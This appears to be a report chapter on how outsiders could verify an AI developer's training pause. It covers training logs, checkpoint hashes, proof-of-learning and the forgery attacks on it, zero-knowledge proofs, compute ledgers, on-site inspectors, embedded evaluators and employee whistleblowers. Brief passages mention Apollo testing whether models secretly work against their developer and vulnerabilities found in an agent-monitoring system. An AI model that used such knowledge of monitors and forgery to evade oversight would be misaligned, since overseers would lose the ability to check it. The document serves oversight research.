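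An auditor should also be suspicious of a long run on thousands of chips with no recorded failures. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

The developer's administrators can edit training logs. They could, for example, copy the log of last year's run and change the dates. Taking daily fingerprints of the logs makes this harder, as it does for a cloud provider's records. If a secret job wrote no log, the auditor's only clue would be GPU-hours that the logs don't account for.

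### Fingerprints of checkpoints

Developers can compute a checkpoint's fingerprint, or hash, with a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. A tiny change to one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Nor does anybody know a practical way to recover the weights from a hash, so a developer can publish it without revealing them.

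At the start of a pause, the developer would publish a hash of the model it is using. The hash is only 32 bytes long, even for a trillion-weight model whose file takes up about 2 TB. Six weeks later, an evaluator would pick some of the servers that answer customers, hash the weights loaded on them and compare the result with the published hash.

A hash match proves that the two files are identical, but not that the developer trained no other model. The developer could copy the file on the first day, train the copy for six weeks and still produce the original on request. The match also does not show that the published checkpoint was the developer's newest.

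A checkpoint hash that differs from the registered one does not prove that training took place, because converting the weights to a more compact number format or saving them in a different order also changes the hash. Before the pause begins, the developer should therefore register the hash of every version it intends to use.

Hashes also help enforce the specimen clause's ban on building the next large run on weights produced during the pause. If the run starts from an existing checkpoint, the evaluator can check whether that checkpoint's hash was on the list from the first day.

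### Proof-of-learning

A hash identifies a checkpoint but contains no information about how the developer made it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a record that does. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who had trained it, and customers to be able to check that a company they had hired really did the training. The procedure has five steps:

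1. The developer starts from random weights, or from a checkpoint that has a proof of its own.
2. It trains as usual and saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. For each step it records the settings, the pieces of data used and a hash of that data.
3. It signs and timestamps the record so that it can't change it later.
4. The verifier picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first one and repeats the *k* steps with the recorded data and settings.
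5. The verifier compares its own weights, *W′*, with the developer's next checkpoint, *W*, and accepts the segment if they are close enough:

**distance between W′ and W ≤ δ**

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between chips. It must be larger than these differences but far smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. The verifier also tests statistically whether the initial weights look random. Otherwise a developer could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the finished model's weights were a random initialization.

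A verifier needs 8 to 16 TB of data per checkpoint to resume training a trillion-weight model, so 100 checkpoints take up to 1,600 TB. Repeating 5% of a run that took 100 million GPU-hours would use 5 million GPU-hours, as much as the specimen clause allows for all smaller training jobs. Jia and colleagues reduce the computation by repeating only the segments in which the weights changed most, because they expect a forged record to contain a sudden jump.

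### Attacks on the protocol

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as honest training. If forging took less, a developer could fake the record of a permitted job during a pause and use the GPU-hours it saved for something else.

Another research group soon published attacks that seemed to refute the argument. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include several of the protocol's inventors, could not get one of those attacks to work and found that a verifier could block another by asking for checkpoints closer together. But their paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, also introduces new attacks that are more reliable and require much less computation.

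Fang and colleagues trace proof-of-learning's vulnerability to forgery to two features of the protocol. First, the verifier must accept small differences caused by rounding, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. Nobody understands the noise in training well enough to set the tolerance precisely. Second, the verifier checks only part of the record, so a forger who knows how it chooses segments can steer it towards harmless ones. Choosing at random would prevent the steering, but a small sample could still miss a single false segment. Fang and colleagues conclude that no provably robust version is possible without a better theory of how deep learning works. They suggest making developers commit to details such as the dataset in advance.

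### Checks on the training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment. One uses the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just been trained on. The verifier takes 1% of the text in each segment and measures how well the nearby checkpoints predict it, compared with similar text that the developer kept out of training. In a genuine record, the model's advantage on the segment's text jumps at the checkpoint right after the segment and then fades. If the developer made up the checkpoints, the jump is missing.

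This test also gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed training the developer skipped. The verifier ranks the held-back text by how much the model improved on it during the segment and notes the score that cuts off the lowest tenth. Text the model trained on should rarely score that low, but about a tenth of any skipped text should. If 5% of the segment's text does, the developer skipped at most about half the segment (5% ÷ 10%). The true share may be much smaller, so the verifier would repeat the segment to find it. Skipped training is a particular concern during a pause because it lets a developer claim more GPU-hours than a job used.

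Choi and colleagues also make it harder to invent data that fits existing checkpoints. The developer has to calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset and a random number, so changing a single character in the data changes the entire order.

The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run, not counting any segments the verifier repeats. Choi and colleagues tried them on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. They found that the memory effect gets stronger in larger models, which is encouraging. But they call the tests an opening proposal and don't claim the tests are provably secure. A developer could still add a modest amount of undeclared data to a few segments without being detected. The verifier also has to see the developer's data, code and weights.

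The tests don't work for reinforcement learning. The developer can't hash the dataset in advance, because the model generates it during the run.

### Removing the differences between chips

A verifier that could reproduce the weights exactly would need no error tolerance for a forger to exploit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that reproduced the weights of small models exactly. The chips calculate with more digits than the final weights need and round the result after each layer, so two types of chip almost always get the same number. When a result is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice.

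The auditor and the developer can then compare hashes instead of weights. Each builds a Merkle tree by combining the hashes of its checkpoints in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until one hash is left. If the two final hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the auditor follows the mismatch back through the pairs to the first checkpoint that differs, which takes ten steps for 1,024 checkpoints. The auditor can then show a judge where the two runs diverged, and the judge needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

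In tests on three types of Nvidia chip, the weights matched exactly for models with up to 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The size of the rounding records is a bigger obstacle. GPT-2 produced about 18 MB of them for a step of 512 tokens, so a trillion tokens would produce about 35 million GB, and a frontier model would produce more per token. Srivastava and colleagues have also not yet adapted the method to training spread over many chips, as all frontier training is.

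### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All the methods above require someone outside the developer to see its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. For one training step, the developer would publish hashes of the data and of the weights before and after. It would then generate a proof that it holds files with these hashes, and that applying the agreed training step to the old weights and the data gives the new weights. The verifier can check the proof quickly. If the mathematics is sound, the developer can't produce a valid proof of a false statement in any realistic amount of time.

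The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reviews what earlier systems achieved. The table also includes an image-model result that Srivastava and colleagues cite.

| Model | What the system proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 81 million weights | Inference | About 1 hour |
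| Language model, 13 billion weights | One pass of inference | Under 15 minutes |
| Image model, 10 million weights | One training step on 16 images | 22 minutes |
| Language model, 13 billion weights | One step of fine-tuning a small set of added weights | About 4 minutes |

Proving 100,000 steps for the image model at 22 minutes each would take more than four years, and a model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. The 4,200 GPU-hour job described earlier would then need about 2 billion GPU-hours, twice what a million chips supply in six weeks.

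Like FlashProve, these systems use a whole-number version of the model, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one AI chips normally do.

### The blueprint for 2 to 10% overhead

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that earlier systems need so much computation because they try to prove everything. In their design, the developer first publishes hashes of its data, its starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During the run, the chips also hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step, while network taps hash the traffic between servers. An inspector later picks a step and some random entries from its results. The developer runs the step again on ordinary chips and proves only that the chosen entries are correct and match the hashes. By checking 4,605 random entries, the inspector would be almost certain to catch an error that affected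 1% of all the entries in those results. The proof could also include a running total of FLOP, to show that the run stayed under an agreed limit.

For a run the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, they estimate that all this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. They think a proof of concept could be ready for use in about 36 months, or around the middle of 2029. Only part of the argument rests on measurements.

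| Part of the design | Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips give identical results every time | Adds 1.6 to 8.2% | Figures for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | Adds 0.5 to 1.5% | An estimate for optimized software; a less refined version adds 1.6 to 3.3% |
| Proving the sampled entries | Costs a fraction of a percent of the training budget | Calculations only |
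| Matching network traffic to the training calculation | Possible by three routes | No standard format exists yet |
| Proof of concept in 36 months | Depends on coordinated work on 13 open problems | A forecast |

The plan describes its target values as "not yet measured". Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full training step for a language model in the number formats that chips use. The plan's first goal is such a proof for a model with a million weights. It identifies this as the riskiest part of the work, because a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign of the protocol.

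The low overhead also depends on checking very few steps, because by their figures the proof for one step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, or roughly 7,400 GPU-hours. It also depends on how the developer divides the model among its chips. Many developers split individual layers between the chips in a server, and with current software, making that arrangement give identical results every time reduces communication speed by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 random hardware errors in a run of 10 million GPU-hours, and a single one can look just like tampering.

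For a pause, the design's narrow scope is a more serious problem than its cost. It covers only single-site pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or the many frontier models that use only part of their network at a time. If a pause forbids pretraining, the design could verify almost none of the work still allowed. It would be more useful for showing that a run stayed below a FLOP limit, or for checking the first large run after a pause.

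### From proven work to the absence of other work

None of these proofs can show directly that a developer did not train something. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit's answer is to show that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did. A hidden run can't have used the GPU-hours that a proven job needed, so subtracting those from the total in the compute ledger gives an upper limit on hidden work:

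**possible hidden work = all GPU-hours − GPU-hours that the proven uses needed**

For example, a small site with 1,000 H100s has 1,008,000 GPU-hours available over a six-week pause. The parties want to rule out any run of 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training above 10²³ FLOP, the limits in the draft international agreement. The developer's ledger lists three uses of the GPU-hours, and the inspector tests each one.

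| Use | GPU-hours in the ledger | Evidence | GPU-hours the inspector accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 600,000 | Recomputation of a random sample | 600,000 |
| Fine-tuning small models | 200,000 | Proof-of-learning, with 1% of the steps repeated | 120,000 |
| Switched off | 150,000 | Electricity meter | 150,000 |
| Unproven remainder | 58,000 | None | 138,000 |

If the inspector accepted the ledger as it stands, 58,000 GPU-hours would be unaccounted for, enough for about 8 × 10²² FLOP at 40% utilization, which is below both limits. But when the inspector repeats 1% of the fine-tuning steps, they take 1,200 GPU-hours instead of the 2,000 in the ledger. The developer did train the models it declared, but it overstated how long this took. The unaccounted time therefore grows to 138,000 GPU-hours, enough for 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The inspector can still rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but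 not forbidden post-training.

Inspectors should therefore count the GPU-hours the work would have needed if done efficiently, not the GPU-hours the developer reports. This requires a good estimate of how fast a job could have run. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates as an unsolved research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool inspectors who repeat only part of the work.

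The inspector also needs to know when the work was done. A developer could fine-tune its small models in February and present the records as March's work, leaving its chips free in March. A timestamp doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that a record existed by a certain date. The inspector could extend the method of Choi and colleagues by supplying a fresh random number at the start of each job and requiring the developer to calculate the data order from it. The developer could not have done the job earlier, because it would not have known the order. The inspector should also check for duplicate hashes, so that the developer can't use one job to account for two sets of GPU-hours.

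A fresh random number could also help after the pause. If the evaluator draws one on 12 April, the day after the pause in the specimen clause ends, and the next large model's data order depends on it, the developer can't have begun training that model during the pause. This would hold even if the inspectors had miscounted the chips, but it would apply only to that model, and the developer might have trained another and kept it secret.

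Even perfect proofs can't account for chips that are missing from the census. Another 100 missing chips at this site could add 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP to the hidden total.

The memory snapshots in Shavit's design could expose a run that the developer left out of the ledger, because the developer would have to show which declared run produced each snapshot that an inspector picked. If a hidden run took up 6% of the chips' time, 50 random snapshots would probably include one that the developer couldn't explain. But the chips would need firmware that their owner can't tamper with, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

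Reinforcement learning (RL) remains the largest gap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that developers could record the random numbers used in each of the model's attempts at a task, so that a verifier could reproduce the attempts. They would start with mathematics and programming tasks, which software can score automatically. Until someone makes this work, a cautious inspector would count GPU-hours spent on RL as unproven. If a developer with a million chips used 10% of its computing time for permitted RL, about 100 million GPU-hours would be unproven, enough to pretrain a model with 1.45 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The specimen clause's cap on GPU-hours would keep the unproven total far smaller.

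## Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

Verifying that training has stopped requires people to seal the computer room, choose which job to rerun and decide whether an odd record is a mistake or a lie. Outsiders could do this work as resident inspectors or embedded evaluators. A resident inspector works permanently at a data center and watches the machines. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and reads plans, messages and test results.

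| Breach | Inspector at the data center | Evaluator inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on chips that should be off | Would notice from seals and meters | Might read about it in capacity plans |
| Pretraining at a declared site | Would see thousands of linked chips at work, but not which model they train | Could find the job, its checkpoints and the team running it |
| Pretraining at an undeclared site | Would see nothing | Might notice invoices, travel or unexplained test results |
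| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | Would probably mistake it for customer service | Could find the new checkpoints and scores |
| Saving a model's attempts to train on later | Would see ordinary inference | Might find the stored data or the plan to use it |
| Using a new model for research too early | Would see nothing | Could find it in usage logs |
| Announcing a delay to a run that nobody had scheduled | Would see nothing | Could compare dated planning documents |

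Inspectors and evaluators can achieve more if they are allowed to talk to each other. If technicians connect 600 previously separate racks, the inspector sees it happen and the evaluator can look up who ordered the work. If the evaluator reads a message about a job on a cluster that should be off, the inspector can go and check the seals.

### A working routine for the data center

In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, because they think reliable checks on chip use probably require it. They expect tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to reduce the number of inspections later. For sites that nobody has declared, their plan includes challenge inspections, which are visits to places under suspicion. During a six-week pause, a small team at a declared site might work like this:

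| Task | When | What the inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | In full before the pause, then a weekly sample | Read serial numbers from racks they choose and look them up in the census |
| Seals | Daily | Check the seals on the doors and power connections of switched-off racks |
| Cameras | Continuously | Record entrances and aisles, but not screens |
| Cabling | Weekly, and after any unexplained work | Trace cables and compare them with the agreed network diagram |
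| Job scheduler | At random moments each day | Pick a rack, ask which job it is running, and compare the answer with the power reading and the compute ledger |
| Unannounced visit | On random days | A second team repeats some of these checks |

A seal is useful only if nobody can replace it unnoticed. Nuclear inspectors use one type made of a loop of plastic optical fibers. Closing the loop cuts some of the fibers at random, and the inspector photographs the pattern of light that still gets through. Anyone who broke the loop would have to reproduce that pattern in a new one to hide the break.

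Checking cables takes little effort and works well against large clusters. Suppose the operator of a site with 400,000 chips in 4,000 racks has promised to keep fast links within groups of 2,000 chips. A forbidden cluster of 60,000 chips would fill 600 racks, so inspectors who traced the cables of 30 randomly chosen racks would have a 99% chance of checking at least one rack in the cluster. But a cluster of 6,900 chips, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in six weeks, would fill only 69 racks. The same sample would have about a 41% chance of including one of those, and inspectors would need to trace about 170 racks to raise the chance to 95%.

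The scheduler is the developer's own software, so the developer could make it display a false job name. This is harder if the inspector asks about a rack without warning, because the false entry must already exist and match the rack's power draw. The inspector can also take a daily fingerprint of the scheduler's records, as with training logs.

Occasional visits are better at catching slow violations than fast ones. The cluster of 6,900 chips would need all six weeks for its run, but one of 69,000 would finish in just over four days. If inspectors came on random days, once a week on average, they would almost certainly arrive during the slow run but would have only a 46% chance of arriving within any given four days. Permanent staffing solves this, but covering one post day and night takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each inspector works perhaps 35 of them. Two posts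 at each of ten sites would need about 100 inspectors.

Inspectors who walk a data center's aisles will learn things a competitor would like to know, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through "managed access", under which the host may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers. Inspectors can still choose rooms at random, and the host has to try to settle their doubts about anything it hides in some other way.

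*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too. It describes a privacy problem as one side needing to learn something the other wants to keep private, and calls the problem mutual if this is true in both directions. During a training halt, a developer might want to hide its model's architecture, while inspectors need to hide which racks they will pick tomorrow and which employees have talked to them.

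### Nuclear sites, slaughterhouses and banks

The International Atomic Energy Agency has roughly 300 inspectors for more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, so it visits most sites periodically and uses cameras and seals between visits. It decides how quickly it needs to detect diverted material by estimating how long a state would take to turn that material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors verifying a training pause could set their schedule in the same way, based on how long a forbidden training run would take.

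Inspecting AI developers differs from nuclear inspection in what an inspector can still find afterwards. Missing plutonium still exists, and it leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cotton swab years later. Computation leaves no such trace, so if nobody recorded what a chip was doing, an inspector who arrives a day later will probably never know.

Arms control has also used permanent inspectors. From 1988, under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gate. This works for missiles, which have to leave by road or rail, but it could miss a trained model sent out over a network.

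American meat inspection is far more labor-intensive, with more than 7,000 Department of Agriculture inspection staff for about 6,800 plants in recent years. They must examine every carcass at slaughter, and a plant can't sell meat without their mark of approval. A strict government could give inspectors verifying a training pause a similar power to stop work. But violations would be harder to recognize than disease on a carcass, which is often visible, because a server rack that is training a model looks the same from the aisle as one that is answering customers' queries.

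Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks (UA.News, *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch). Even a large resident team can miss what a company leaves out of its reports. In 2012, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. That year the bank lost about $6 billion on trades in London, and a Senate investigation found that it had omitted data about those trades from its reports to the regulator.

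Bank examiners can demand any record, and the bank can't make them leave, but most of their findings are confidential by law. METR may publish its findings, but it sees only what Anthropic has agreed to show it.

### METR's two projects at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

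A day earlier, METR had proposed that developers let outside reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Limits on evaluators' access matter more for some checks than for others. An evaluator doesn't need to know the model's architecture to confirm that no large pretraining job ran, but would need to know it to compare the next run's code with the code from before the pause. Without customer data, METR can't tell whether an outside firm is buying model outputs to sell them back as training data.

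The better-known METR report came from a separate project that measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates the work from 12 August to 29 October, about 11 weeks. METR received scores for unreleased models, historical data on pretraining and RL, training compute in many areas, internal surveys and documents. According to the report, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, with particularly sensitive topics excluded, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases.

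METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with much uncertainty. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

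ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

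His argument for redaction is reasonable for a report about why research has sped up, because most of the evidence is information that competitors want. But it would be a poor reason to redact an answer about a pause, because saying that no pretraining job ran between two dates reveals almost nothing about how to train a model. To get the evidence itself to readers who need it, thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

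### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI gives them access to some of the resources its researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

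These assessments concern alignment and safeguards. Apollo, for example, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire's work includes monitoring training runs, so it might see whether a particular run was active, but that would not confirm that no other run existed.

| Arrangement | Size | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
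| METR's research assessment at Anthropic | 11 weeks, about 15 interviews | Selected internal data and documents | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No approval needed, narrowly defined redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
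| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a halted training run had restarted, Apollo would need job records or OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. It could still disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

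### Could METR confirm the pretraining delay?

METR may already have seen evidence that pretraining was originally due to start in November. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, three days before the research assessment ended, and METR's material included forecasts for a future model. A September document giving a November start date would support Amodei's account, but nobody outside the two organizations knows whether METR saw one.

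The research assessment can't show what happened in November and December, because it had ended by then. It does suggest that this kind of access is enough to date training runs, because METR published the months in which Anthropic finished training three internal models, as The Indian Express reported. The six embedded evaluators are better placed to check the delay, since they arrived before it began.

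Whether embedded evaluators could confirm a delay at Anthropic depends on details the company has not made public. Access equal to a risk assessment team's may not include the job scheduler of every cluster. The evaluators would need to see Anthropic's restricted clusters and the records of chips it rents elsewhere. If they also had a list of checkpoints and the original schedule, they could probably say with some confidence whether the delay was real.

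Nobody appears to have publicly asked METR to do this, and METR has not announced that it will. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period also appears to have no one assigned to verify it. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay mentions an evaluator who could judge what counts as capabilities work, but doesn't mention anyone who would check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model.

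If METR took on the task, it should commit to publishing a statement on fixed dates, perhaps every two weeks. Otherwise nobody could tell whether its silence meant that it had found nothing, had not looked or was still arguing over a redaction.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests. Drawing on security audits of large organizations, he argues that two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach but leave the rest unexamined.

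He is probably right about a general audit, which would have to cover security, testing, misuse and much else. Evaluators checking a pretraining delay can ignore most of that. Suppose the scheduler lists 10,000 jobs over six weeks, and 200 of them used more than 1,000 chips. At an hour per job, two people could review those 200 in two and a half weeks. They could use the remaining time to look for large jobs that someone had split up or left off the list.

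METR's other work shows that very small teams can find problems when the question is narrow. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks in 2026 testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Finding a single weakness was enough for that task, but a team confirming a pause has to be reasonably sure that it has not missed anything.

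The more a pause forbids, the weaker the argument for a small team becomes. If it also limits RL and small experiments, the evaluators can't skip the 9,800 smaller jobs, which would take six people about 41 weeks to review at an hour per job. They could review a random sample instead, or use AI systems to sort the jobs. They would also have no time to count chips, so someone else would have to do the work at the data centers.

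Limited access can constrain evaluators as much as a shortage of staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that companies often give external evaluators limited time, information and access to models, which makes the evaluators' conclusions less reliable. Ten more METR employees would add little if none of them could open the records of the restricted clusters.

### Funding, independence and capture

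METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering. Its money comes from donations, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would not bankrupt it.

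The evaluator would lose access, however, which it can hardly work without. Reuters notes that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A developer could decline to renew its arrangement with an evaluator that had embarrassed it, and other evaluators would conclude that they risk the same.

METR has still criticized Anthropic in public. Its May review of the company's February risk report found that the section on AI research and development did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The review's criticisms included the small sample and the wording of a staff survey. In November, METR found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to an Associated Press account carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group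 says*.

This record is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions. Accusing a listed company of breaking its word about a pause would be a bigger step, because it could move the share price and bring lawsuits. METR's staff would also have to be willing to make that accusation against people they see every day.

Regulators have long worried that inspectors come to share the outlook of the people they inspect, which economists call capture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years. A six-week pause is too short for rotation to make a difference, but an evaluator might already have worked at a company for a year when the pause begins. In a field this small, the prospect of a job and shares at an AI company may be a bigger risk than familiarity. It would help to have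 a waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have assessed, and a contract that prevents the developer from ending their access during a pause.

METR's six evaluators use laptops issued by Anthropic. Companies can normally monitor the machines they issue, so Anthropic could in principle see which records the evaluators open and whom they write to. The developer has a legitimate reason to want this control, because its secrets might leak from an evaluator's own computers. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026, though it believes nobody gained access to sensitive information in either. A read-only terminal set up by the developer, with access logs held by a third party, might satisfy both sides.

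## Employees as witnesses

When Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, a LessWrong commenter argued that an insider would blow the whistle if the pause were a sham. Insiders would know things that job records leave out. Records can show that 20,000 chips ran reinforcement learning for a week, but only the engineers know whether the run was meant to repair a fault or raise coding scores. They also know whether a better learning rate was a lucky guess or the result of experiments during the pause, and whether anyone had really planned to start pretraining in November.

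Outsiders can learn what employees know by asking them to sign statements, giving them a safe way to report a breach, or interviewing them. All three methods rely on secrets being hard for a large group to keep. Baker and colleagues consider them cheap and unusually quick to set up, but can't say how reliable they are, because a violator might involve only a few loyal people.

### Signed statements

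Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions should periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way or planned. For a pause like the one in the specimen clause, each person should vouch only for what they are in a position to know.

| Signatory | Specimen statement |
|---|---|
| Head of pretraining | "I have asked everyone on my team. None of us has changed the weights of a Large Model since 1 March, or knows of anyone who has" |
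| Head of reinforcement learning | "Annex A lists every set of model-written attempts that we have kept" |
| Head of computing clusters | "The compute ledger covers every cluster to which my team can send work" |
| Head of compute purchasing | "I have not approved or paid for any computing capacity that is missing from the census" |
| Five engineers whom the evaluator picks at random | "Nobody has asked me to relabel, hide or postpone recording a job" |

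The first statement begins with "I have asked everyone" because a manager who signs only "to the best of my knowledge" can avoid lying by not asking anyone. The developer should also have to report any change of signatory. Otherwise it could replace someone who refused to sign without the evaluator knowing, and that refusal may be the most useful thing the evaluator could learn.

Some employees who would stay silent about continued training will refuse to sign a false statement that it has stopped. How many refuse will depend partly on the penalty. Scher models the signed statements on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which sets criminal penalties for executives who certify false financial reports. No comparable law appears to cover statements about a voluntary pause, except those that executives make to investors. A contract could make signatories forfeit shares for lying, but an outside party would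 have to be able to enforce it, since the developer would be unlikely to punish people for a lie it had asked them to tell.

### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose *N* people know about a breach and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it before the pause ends. The chance that at least one of them does so follows the same formula as the random sampling of records:

**chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

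| People who know | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A probability of 1% is plausible because a six-week pause leaves little time for reporting. If someone had a 10% chance of reporting within a year, spread evenly, their chance of reporting within six weeks would be about 1.2%.

To estimate *N*, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for well-known models. OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, including 85 core contributors. Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out people who might notice a secret run, such as data center staff and suppliers, but include many whom a secret run would not need, such as those who prepare a model for release.

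Some breaches need far fewer people. Two engineers could run the small scaling experiments that improve the next model. If an executive falsely claimed that a training run had been scheduled to start in November, perhaps only a handful of planners would know that no start date had ever been set.

The same formula shows how much outsiders can learn from an absence of reports. If an observer initially puts the chance of a breach at 50%, 200 people would know about it, and *p* is 1%, six weeks without a report should lower the observer's estimate to about 12%. If 20 people would know, the estimate should fall only to 45%.

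False reports complicate the use of employees as witnesses. If a fully compliant company has 5,000 employees and each has a 0.1% chance of mistakenly reporting a breach, there is a 99% chance of at least one such report. Evaluators should therefore investigate a report before concluding that a breach occurred. The investigation can be quick if the report names a cluster or a job, because an evaluator who would otherwise have to search 10,000 job records can go straight to the relevant one.

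### Why employees tend to stay silent together

The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but people who work together share reasons to keep quiet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a team is so loyal or frightened that none of its members will ever report, and that otherwise each member has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report from a team of 200 falls from 87% to 49%. Adding more people cannot raise it above 50%.

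Owning shares gives employees a common financial interest. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. If a report of cheating reversed that gain, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose about $690,000.

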